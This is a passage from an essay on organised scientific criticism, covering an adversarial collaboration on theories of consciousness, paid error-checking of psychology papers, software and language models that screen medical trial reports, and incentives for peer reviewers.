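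| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly. This failed on the agreed measure but appeared on another one. | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. This failed. |

The missing ignition was the worst result for the workspace theory. A person's experience changes when a picture vanishes, so according to the theory, the brain should have broadcast that change. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted activity both when the picture appeared and when it vanished. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so the method was able to detect it.

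The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. According to the theory, the state of the network, including its connections, determines what a person experiences. The result counts a little less against the theory because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas involved.

Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict, but invited readers to weigh the evidence and let each side add its own interpretation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data, and neither side appears to have given up its theory. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* describes the closest thing to a concession. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports integrated information theory, lost a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists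 would by then have found the seat of consciousness in the brain. Koch conceded only that the question was still open.

The project did not calm everyone down, either. After the team announced its first results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes that year as a low point in relations between the camps.

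Each theory has an abstract core and a claim about where in the brain the process happens, and the experiment could test only the claim about location. Supporters can therefore revise that claim and keep the core, as Duhem would have predicted. This is harder to do unnoticed because each side had agreed in writing, in advance, that these results would count against its theory.

Undecided readers can still learn something when both theories' predictions fail. Suppose a reader gives each theory a 20% chance of being right and all other theories together 60%. Each theory's main prediction has a 20% chance of failing if the theory is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. After both predictions fail, each theory has a 7% chance of being right and the others together have 86%. The reader has no more reason than before to prefer either of the two, but has good reason to look at other theories.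 Some of those should also become less likely, because they make the same predictions. For instance, according to some of them, the prefrontal cortex also supplies the content of what we see.

Other researchers plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Under the *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, they will keep collecting data on some questions until the likelihood ratio reaches ten, meaning that the results are ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival.

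### Paying people to find errors

Adversarial collaboration needs two rivals who will spend years working together. Paying somebody to look for mistakes is simpler. Organisations that do this before acting on a plan often call the critics a red team, a name from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy.

*Pandora's Box* (2024) describes the ERROR project, which pays reviewers to check the code, statistics and references of highly cited psychology papers. They get a fee for each paper and a bonus for any errors they find. The psychologist Malte Elson of the University of Bern started it with a 2010 economics paper in mind. The paper, by two Harvard researchers, influenced European governments that were cutting spending to reduce their debts. Nobody noticed its errors until a PhD student tried to reproduce the results three years later. The researchers supplied their data and admitted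 the errors, but maintained that their conclusions were sound.

Bonuses and penalties affect how strict a critic will be. Suppose a checker earns 100 francs for each error that an independent referee confirms and loses nothing for a false alarm. The checker then profits from reporting anything that might be wrong, and the referee has to go through it all. If each false alarm loses the checker 25 francs, it pays to report only doubts that are at least 20% likely to be right. With a penalty of 100 francs, the figure rises to 50%. Whoever pays the checker can therefore set the checker's response criterion by choosing the penalty, but an editor can't do this with a hostile volunteer.

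A fixed fee also matters because checkers paid only a bonus would avoid papers that looked sound, and nobody would learn which influential papers had survived a serious search for errors. Knowing this may be more useful to people who rely on those papers than a list of errors in the bad ones.

### Programs that check papers

Software can check far more papers than people can. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* reports on a program that reads the table describing a medical trial's patients before treatment. If the researchers assigned treatments at random, the groups should differ about as much as expected by chance. The program flags groups that differ too much or too little.

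Some flags revealed real problems, such as an error in the table or a study that its authors had wrongly called a randomised trial. Others were false alarms. For example, the program flagged a paper that compared patients who had responded to a treatment with those who hadn't. Those groups differ legitimately, because nobody assigned patients to them at random. A person has to check the flags, or the authors can explain them.

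Language models can read a paper's text as well as its tables. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* compares how well several models check published trials against CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should contain, and finds that the results differ between models. Such checks could catch many omissions, since an earlier survey of 463 abstracts in five leading medical journals found that the abstracts followed only 67% of the guidelines.

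Checking a list is easier than finding a flaw, because each item is either there or not. A program that searches for flaws also has to raise very few false alarms, since most papers probably have no serious error. Suppose that 50 papers in 1,000 have one, and that a program catches 40 of them. If it also flags 10% of the sound papers, it raises 95 false alarms and only 30% of its flags are right, so an editor will soon stop reading its reports carefully. If it flags 2% of the sound papers, 68% of its flags are right.

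Computer programs have no theory to defend and don't get tired of checking sums, so they could take over much of what hostile reviewers now do best. They can apply the same checks to welcome and unwelcome results, which Mahoney's reviewers failed to do.

### What critics get for their trouble

Most reviewers work without pay or public credit, yet many put in a great deal of effort. One of Mahoney's reviewers wrote nearly 2,000 words, and another worked out a statistical analysis by hand for a fictitious experiment. But almost half of the reviewers whom Godlee, Gale and Martyn approached sent nothing back.

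Journals could give reviewers credit by asking them to sign their reports. Fiona Godlee has argued for this, partly because hiding identities works badly. In four trials, reviewers who weren't told the authors' names guessed them correctly 23% to 42% of the time. Signing doesn't seem to make reviews worse, since four of five trials found no difference in quality. But it exposes junior scientists who criticise somebody powerful and may later need that person's support for a job or a grant.

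Another obstacle for critics who want to test a published claim is that editors and reviewers are biased against publishing exact repetitions of earlier studies. MacCoun reports that such repetitions are fairly rare, partly because of this bias. Scientists need publications for their careers, so spending time on a repetition that no journal wants sets them back.

Registered reports remove some of the risk that a critic's work will go unpublished, because the critic can get a promise of publication before doing it. Adversarial collaborations go further by making the critic an author, so a good objection counts as research as well as helping a rival. But these collaborations take a long time. The consciousness project took seven years, which an established theorist can commit to much more easily than someone on a three-year contract.
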